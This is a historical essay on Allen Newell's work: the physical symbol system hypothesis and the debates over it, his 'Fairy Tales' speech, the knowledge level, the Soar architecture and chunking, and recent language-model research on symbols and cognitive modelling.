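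The evidence was too weak to support the claim. Each program handled a narrow set of tasks, so they provided little evidence about general intelligence. A symbolic program can also match some of a person's steps even if the brain doesn't work that way. The lack of competing hypotheses was a fair argument in 1975, but it would hold only until one appeared.

### Dreyfus, Searle and the neural networks

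The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking this programme for a decade by then. RAND hired him to evaluate its AI work, and he concluded that Newell and Simon could make computers solve certain kinds of problem but had learned nothing about intelligence itself. According to Brey (2001), RAND released his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965 over their objections.

Dreyfus thought that human skill depends on a body and a background of know-how that nobody could write down as facts and rules. In a later essay, he and his brother Stuart traced the symbol hypothesis to rationalist philosophy and to Ludwig Wittgenstein's early idea that the mind pictures a world of "atomic facts".

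Some of the replies were rude. Seymour Papert of MIT, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), called Dreyfus's conclusions "banal" and remarked that his Aunt Agatha held them just as firmly. Newell and Simon preferred to respond by building programs, since they believed the success or failure of that work would decide the matter. Later events support about half of Dreyfus's case. The programs that eventually mastered ordinary language did so without a hand-written stock of facts and rules, but they run on digital computers and have no bodies.

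In 1980, John Searle objected by imagining a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook for choosing which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the whole system understands, even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

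Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't directly refute the hypothesis, which is about intelligent *action*, because the room acts intelligently by assumption. Nilsson (2007), in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*, lists a related problem among the main attacks, "symbol grounding", which is the worry that symbols need some connection to the world. Newell and Simon's definition addresses this in principle, because designation requires access to the object. But most of their programs had little such access, and the Logic Theorist's symbols, for example, gave access only to other symbols.

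The neural-network researchers were the most serious challengers because they had a working alternative. A neural network stores information as numbers spread over many simple units and learns by adjusting the connections between them. As *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) recounts, these networks displaced much of symbolic AI from the 1980s on.

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known defence of symbols. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A symbol system explains why, because it builds both sentences from the same parts. A neural network might learn one and not the other, so if it handles both, something else has to explain why. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that the brain could be a neural network, but thought it must be running a symbol system.

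### What language models have changed

Large language models, which are neural networks, now excel at logic, mathematics and programming, the traditional domains of symbolic AI. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that this undermines the old case for symbols in the mind. The models combine familiar ideas in new ways and produce new sentences, which people used to treat as signs of symbol processing. Even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about 67 per cent of sentences had a grammatical structure absent from its training data. But the models learned from text and code that people produced using symbolic systems. Griffiths and colleagues therefore still use symbols to describe the problems that minds have to solve, and use neural networks to explain how minds solve them.

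Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, disagree. They retested a network that Lake and Marco Baroni had trained to learn tiny artificial languages. Out of 100 test phrases, it got 51 right in every variation and 25 wrong in every variation. It could learn a word meaning "repeat this" two to eight times, as in its training, but not nine times. These failures are striking, but the network is small and specialised, unlike a current language model. They also argue that good behaviour alone doesn't explain *why* a system is systematic, which is harder to dismiss.

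That requires looking inside the models. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a model's internal numbers encode symbols in particular roles, such as "cats" as the subject of a sentence. When they replaced the numbers with ones calculated from such a structure, the model's behaviour hardly changed. When they edited the structure so that "polite" described economists instead of tourists, the model behaved as if it had read about polite economists. Across 31 kinds of edit on one OpenAI model, about 90 per cent worked.

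McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks are approximately symbolic but not exact symbol systems. This partly supports Newell and Simon's prediction that an intelligent system would prove "upon analysis" to be a symbol system, especially since nobody designed the networks that way. But it does not show necessity as Newell and Simon defined it, because the expressions in their symbol systems were exact and stable, and those in the networks are not.

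The claim that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence is better supported than the claim that they are necessary, but partly on a technicality. Language models run on general-purpose computers, which are physical symbol systems, so if the models are generally intelligent, then a symbol system can be. The same argument doesn't support necessity, because Newell and Simon insisted that they meant the intelligence itself works with symbols, not just that a computer can run any program.

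### The "Fairy Tales" speech

On 17 September 1976 Newell gave a speech, "Fairy Tales", at a party to celebrate his appointment to an endowed professorship. Carnegie Mellon University's symposium booklet reprints it in full. Newell said that everyone is a child with respect to the future, and that fairy stories might help adults face it. He admitted this was an odd thing for a professional cynic to say.

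Newell called computing "the technology of enchantment", and he meant it literally. In fairy tales, ordinary objects act with intelligence. Computers can make real objects do the same because they apply knowledge to action to reach goals, and because they keep getting smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable all at once. People could put intelligence into every corner of the world. He imagined brakes that know how to stop on wet roads, bridges that look after the people crossing them, streetlights that can give directions, and little boxes that work out income tax.

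Newell then turned to the dark tales that other writers on technology preferred. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. In another tale, a jinni escapes from its bottle. In "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for 200 pounds, then wish for the return of their son, who has just been killed, and finally have to wish him back into his grave.

He thought the apprentice's story rested on two "half-fallacies". One is that technology is rigid. Newell saw the broom as a program with a bug, running on a system with no panic button, and expected that computers with more memory and processing power would stop when they should. The other is that technology always does too much damage. He conceded that strip mining and logging had ruined much of the countryside of Western Pennsylvania, but said that computers use less energy and material as they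 improve. He was right about the energy and material needed for each calculation, but did not foresee that people would run so many more calculations that data centres would become major users of electricity.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had used the same three stories as warnings in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). Newell did not name him, but the overlap makes Wiener a likely target. Wiener argued that magic gives you literally what you asked for, which may not be what you wanted. Newell's answer works fairly well for the broom, which only needs to notice that the cistern is full. It works much less well for the monkey's paw, because the problem is that the couple's wish leaves out what they care about most, not that the paw is too rigid to grant it properly. A more capable paw could still grant the wish in a terrible way.

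In Newell's account, the hero must face "great dangers" and grow in virtue and understanding before the happy ending. He had faith that people would pass these trials, with help from "magic friends", but he never said what the trials would be.

He was blunter in private. Around the same time, he repeated to Pamela McCorduck the common view that machines and people would each do what they do best, and then called it "bullshit". Machines would keep getting smarter, he said, and "there won't be much left for humans to do". McCorduck published this decades later, so the wording may not be exact. The remark is consistent with the speech, since an enchanted land could be safe and comfortable and still have little work for people, but Newell didn't mention that prospect in the fairy tale he told at the party.

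## AAAI president, Soar and the last years, 1980–1992

In 1980 Newell became the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for a field then about 25 years old. He gave its first presidential address at Stanford on 19 August 1980. A later printing of the address is dated 1982, which *In Pursuit of Mind* gives as the date of the address itself. Newell thought the society's main business was to help AI become a science, so he spoke about a scientific problem instead of the society's affairs. In *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), he asked what a system has when it has knowledge.

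AI researchers talked constantly about putting knowledge into programs, but they could not agree how to do it. Ronald Brachman and Brian Smith had just sent researchers a long questionnaire on the subject. The eighty or so replies, many from whole projects, showed no consensus on any substantive question. One respondent called the field's standard practice "the scandal of AI". Newell thought it would help to separate knowledge from the data structures that hold it.

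### The knowledge level

Engineers can describe the same computer at several levels, from circuits with voltages, to logic that handles bits, to a program that handles symbols. A programmer can work without knowing anything about the voltages. Newell proposed another level above the program, the knowledge level, which describes a system only by its goals, what it knows and what it can do, regardless of how the program stores that knowledge.

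People describe each other this way all the time. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has said she will meet you there, you can expect her to turn up without a theory of her brain.

The law of behaviour at this level is the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell added rules for harder cases. If two actions lead to the goal, either is acceptable, and if the agent has two goals, it prefers an action that achieves both.

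He then used the principle to define an agent's knowledge as whatever an observer must credit it with in order to work out its behaviour from its goals. This definition would be circular if the observer could invent a new goal after every failed prediction. Newell answered that goals are fairly stable, so an observer can infer them from past behaviour and use them to predict what comes next.

A bigger problem is that an agent at the knowledge level knows everything that follows from what it knows, which no person does. Someone who has just read a set of mathematical axioms, for example, does not know all the theorems. Newell accepted this and called the knowledge level "radically incomplete". It predicts well that people can find their own bedroom or add up a column of figures, but you have to study the program to predict whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked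 up.

### "The Lady, or the Tiger?"

Newell's best example of this incompleteness came from a short story by Frank Stockton. A king discovers that his daughter has a lover and sends the man into an arena with two identical doors. One door hides a hungry tiger and the other a beautiful woman, whom he must marry if he finds her. The princess learns what is behind each door and that the woman is her main rival in beauty. She signals a door to her lover, and he opens it. Stockton ends the story by asking which door she chose.

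The princess has all the relevant knowledge. Her two goals are to keep her lover alive and to keep him from marrying her rival. Pointing to the lady achieves the first, and pointing to the tiger achieves the second. No action achieves both, so the principle of rationality doesn't determine which she will choose. Newell said that the dilemma "belongs to the princess", not to the scientist trying to describe her.

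A decision theorist would reply that the princess must want one outcome more than the other, and that the model should include the strength of each desire. Newell accepted that preferences could settle some conflicts. But he thought using a complete list of preferences over every possible outcome would mean abandoning the project, because the list would state the agent's choice instead of deriving it from goals and knowledge. His objection is good if the only evidence for the princess's preference is the door she picks, but weaker if her earlier behaviour had already shown whether she was more jealous than loving.

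Newell had drawn a slightly different lesson from the story in 1977, when he retold it to Pamela McCorduck on a flight from Boston to San Francisco. She took his point to be that a computer does only what you tell it to do, but if the program is complicated enough, you can't know exactly what that will be. In this version the difficulty is working out the consequences of fixed instructions, whereas in the 1980 address the princess's difficulty is that her goals conflict. Both versions imply that an observer who knows a system's goals and knowledge may still be unable to predict its behavior without looking inside it, and may have to wait to see what it does.

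### Twenty questions

Newell had been unhappy for years with how psychologists studied the mind. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972), he commented on the papers at a psychology symposium. He admired the experiments but doubted that they would ever add up to a science of the mind.

Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, from the moon illusion to the way people forget a list of words. Psychologists tried to explain these with either-or questions, and he listed 24 of them, such as nature or nurture, and whether the mind does things one at a time or in parallel. Each experiment was supposed to settle one small question, as in the game of twenty questions, but the questions persisted. For example, psychologists were still trying to explain how people report different words played into each ear at once. Donald Broadbent had offered an explanation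 in the 1950s, psychologists had since written hundreds of papers, and an article Newell had just received proposed another explanation.

Newell argued that people can do the same task in different ways, so a result that seems to reveal a fixed fact about memory may only reflect the method the subjects used. Averaging makes this problem worse, and Newell's rule was "Never average over methods". Suppose each person learns something in a single jump, but on different attempts. The group's average will rise smoothly, and a psychologist might wrongly conclude that each person learned gradually.

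He suggested three remedies:

- build models complete enough to perform the whole task;
- study one complicated task, such as chess, in all its detail;
- write a single program that can do many different experimental tasks.

He asked where psychology would be by 1992, which he gave as his own likely retirement date.

Simon later replied that there was a way to win the game. Zenon Pylyshyn wrote in *Allen Newell (1927–1992)*, an obituary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, that only Newell himself took up the paper's challenge. This is unfair to John Anderson, another psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, whose theory ACT* covered memory, learning and problem solving in the early 1980s. Newell credited ACT* with setting the first standard that later theories had to meet.

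### How Soar makes a decision

Newell's own attempt was Soar, which he built with his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. It grew out of a teaching tool he planned in 1981, partly as an excuse to learn Lisp. The name came from "state, operator and result", the basic step in solving a problem. In the summer of 1983 the three decided to commit their research to it.

Soar is a production system, like Newell's toy example of 1973, but all its matching rules fire at once. The program then picks an operator.

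Suppose that Soar controls a robot porter in a hotel lobby. The porter has a heavy suitcase to take to the third floor.

1. The rules that match the situation add what they can to working memory, such as the fact that the room is upstairs.
2. One rule proposes taking the stairs and another proposes taking the lift. No rule says which is better.
3. Soar cannot choose, so it has reached an impasse, in this case a tie. It automatically creates a subgoal, which is to break the tie.
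4. To reach the subgoal, Soar switches to another problem space, where it can try out each option without moving. It works out that the stairs would take four minutes with this suitcase and the lift would take one. It concludes that the lift is better.
5. The tie is over. Soar selects the lift and drops the subgoal.
6. Soar traces which facts led to the conclusion and builds a new rule from them: if the load is heavy, the destination is upstairs and both routes are available, prefer the lift.

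The last step is chunking, and the new rule is a chunk. Next time the chunk acts immediately and the tie never happens.

A tie is only one kind of impasse. If the porter has chosen the lift but has no rule for using one, Soar sets up a subgoal to work out how to use it. That subgoal can reach its own impasse. The General Problem Solver also created subgoals, but Soar creates them whenever it lacks the knowledge to continue, whatever the task.

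A chunk can apply more widely than the case that produced it. The porter's evaluation never used the guest's name or the colour of the carpet, so the new rule doesn't depend on them and will work in other hotels. But if the evaluation also left out the queue for the lift, the rule will too, so chunking can also make a wrong conclusion faster to reach.

Soar follows Newell's third remedy, a single program for many tasks. Its decision procedure and learning mechanism stay fixed while the rules change. What the program knows about a task determines how it searches, and the resulting behaviour amounts to one problem-solving method or another. Newell and Laird designed it this way to avoid giving the program a menu of methods.

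Soar handled an impressive range of tasks for the time. *In Pursuit of Mind* lists versions that reasoned about syllogisms, modelled how children come to understand that rearranging objects doesn't change their number, and redid part of R1, the program that configured computers. One message-handling version learned more than 10,000 rules, and its rule matching did not slow down. Newell and a graduate student, Olin Shivers, also went back to the old letter-puzzle protocols, and Soar modelled the subjects more closely than GPS had.

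### The power law of practice

Chunking began as an attempt to explain why practice helps less and less. In 1979 Newell agreed to write about practice for a symposium. He and Rosenbloom found that the curves from many different skills had the same shape, which they described with a power law:

T = B × N^(−α)

T is the time a person takes on the Nth attempt, B is the time on the first attempt, and α sets how fast they improve. Suppose the first attempt takes 10 seconds and α is 0.4. The tenth attempt takes about 4 seconds, the hundredth about 1.6 and the thousandth about 0.6. The time falls by about 6 seconds over the first ten attempts, but by only about 1 second over the last 900.

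Newell and Rosenbloom proposed that people store patterns as chunks at a steady rate, but that larger chunks are useful less often. In one of their tasks, people saw a row of ten lights, some of them on, and had to press the matching buttons. If the patterns are random, a chunk for two particular lights is useful about once in four attempts, and a chunk for all ten about once in a thousand. So people keep learning, but the larger chunks they learn later rarely save them time.

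Simon reports that the learning in Soar also followed the power law. The law is less secure than it looked in 1981. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort reanalysed the data of individual learners and found that an exponential curve usually fitted them better. Averaging many exponential curves with different speeds can produce what looks like a power law. Newell had warned psychologists about this kind of mistake in his "20 Questions" paper. The finding removes some of the evidence that first made chunking attractive, but it does not refute chunking, since practice gives diminishing returns on either curve.

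### Unified Theories of Cognition

In 1987 Newell gave the William James Lectures at Harvard, which he published in 1990 as *Unified Theories of Cognition*. In the book he argued that psychologists already had enough data to look for a single set of mechanisms behind memory, learning, problem solving, language and other kinds of cognition. He used Soar to show what such a theory would look like. He called Soar "a candidate unified theory" and expected there to be several candidates.

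The book ties Soar to the speed of the brain. Newell reasoned that neural circuits take roughly 10 milliseconds to do anything and that a simple decision takes about 100. A response that takes one second therefore allows only about ten decisions, which rules out many programs that would get the right answer.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 26 commentaries on the book. Earl Hunt and Duncan Luce called Soar "a world view, not a theory". This objection is serious because a programmer can write rules to make Soar do almost anything, so a successful model may show only that the programmer was clever. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice added in 1995 that it was hard to tell which parts of the program were claims about the mind and which just made it run.

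Newell had already answered this sort of objection in 1978, in a passage reprinted in Carnegie Mellon University's symposium booklet. He argued that because the brain is so complicated, a theory of it has to leave some details open at first. Each new result then settles another detail, and eventually "all the chickens will come home to roost". In the book he compared theories to graduate students, whom you try hard not to fail once you have admitted them.

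This is a reasonable way to treat a young theory, but it works only if the theorist keeps the details fixed after settling them. The limit on decisions per second is a constraint of this kind. The rules a programmer writes for each task are much less constrained, so the critics were right that a good fit to one experiment is weak evidence about Soar.

Others asked why anyone should prefer Soar to its rivals. Newell said it was too early to pick a winner. He wanted each theory to match what its rivals could do, in a game of "Anything you can do, I can do", and the field to keep raising the bar for what counts as a contender. Soar's own coverage was patchy. Laird and Rosenbloom admit it was "in many ways a weak vessel" in 1987, with little ability to interact with the world. Edward Feigenbaum has a more basic doubt. He thinks human intelligence evolved so opportunistically that there may be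 no grand theory to find.

### After Newell

Laird has led Soar's development since Newell's death, for most of that time at the University of Michigan. In a 1997 military exercise, Soar programs flew more than 700 simulated missions. Laird's group later added a memory for facts, a memory for past events, mental imagery and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). These additions made Soar more capable, but they meant abandoning one of the project's boldest early claims, that chunking could be the only learning mechanism.

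In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere proposed a "standard model of the mind", a list of features on which Soar, Anderson's ACT-R (the successor to ACT*) and Rosenbloom's newer system Sigma roughly agree. This is some of the convergence Newell hoped for, though the researchers had been reading each other's work for decades.

In 2024 James Kirk, Robert Wray and Laird described a Soar robot that learned household tasks by prompting a large language model for instructions. The model's suggestions were often unsuitable, so the robot requested several, checked them against its stored knowledge of its surroundings and abilities, and prompted the model to correct them. It completed between 77 and 94 per cent of the tasks without help, and all of them when a person could step in. In 2025 the three compared language-model agents with older architectures. They found that the builders of these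 agents had reinvented several familiar designs, and they suggested additions based on the designs still missing.

Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, comes closer to literally meeting Newell's request for one program that does many experiments. They further trained a language model from Meta on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur then predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. It also worked for some experiments that differed from those in its training.

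Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people manage about seven. Researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the questions in some tasks with an instruction to pick a particular option, and Centaur often still chose what the original participants would have chosen. This suggests that it was relying on patterns in the data instead of following the instructions.

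These results are damaging by the standard of "20 Questions". Newell wanted to know the method behind each answer, and a system that remembers 256 digits is not using a human method. Centaur may still be useful as a benchmark. Binz and his colleagues used its predictions to find choices that an existing theory had missed, and then improved the theory. But Centaur mostly shows how predictable people are, and a theory of the mind also has to explain why they are predictable.

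### The last talk and the medal

On 4 December 1991 Newell gave a lecture at Carnegie Mellon called "Desires and Diversions". He had cancer by then, and the lecture was his last public talk. He described his career as the pursuit of one desire, to understand the mind, with several diversions. He spent three slides on his failures and finished with a list of maxims for a life in science, including "Science is in the details" and "Choose a final project to outlast you".

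He did not think Soar was that final project. On one of his slides, he called it "Simply a next project" and listed what it still had to do, such as learn continuously, live a long time and have a sense of itself. He kept working on it during his illness and completed his response to the 26 commentators in his last months. When Laird and Rosenbloom visited him in hospital in July 1992, they talked about Soar for two hours, and Laird said the conversation sharply changed the project's direction.

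Newell also received the National Medal of Science that summer, shortly before he died on 19 July 1992, aged 65. Some accounts wrongly call the award posthumous. According to *Allen Newell (1927–1992)*, President George Bush awarded it "only a month before his death", which means June. At the memorial service on 27 July, Newell's colleague Nico Habermann said that Newell's son Paul had accepted it on his father's behalf about two weeks earlier, or around 13 July. June is the better date, because Habermann was giving a rough figure in a speech, but Newell was alive on both dates. Simon, also speaking at the service, said the medal had given Newell great satisfaction.
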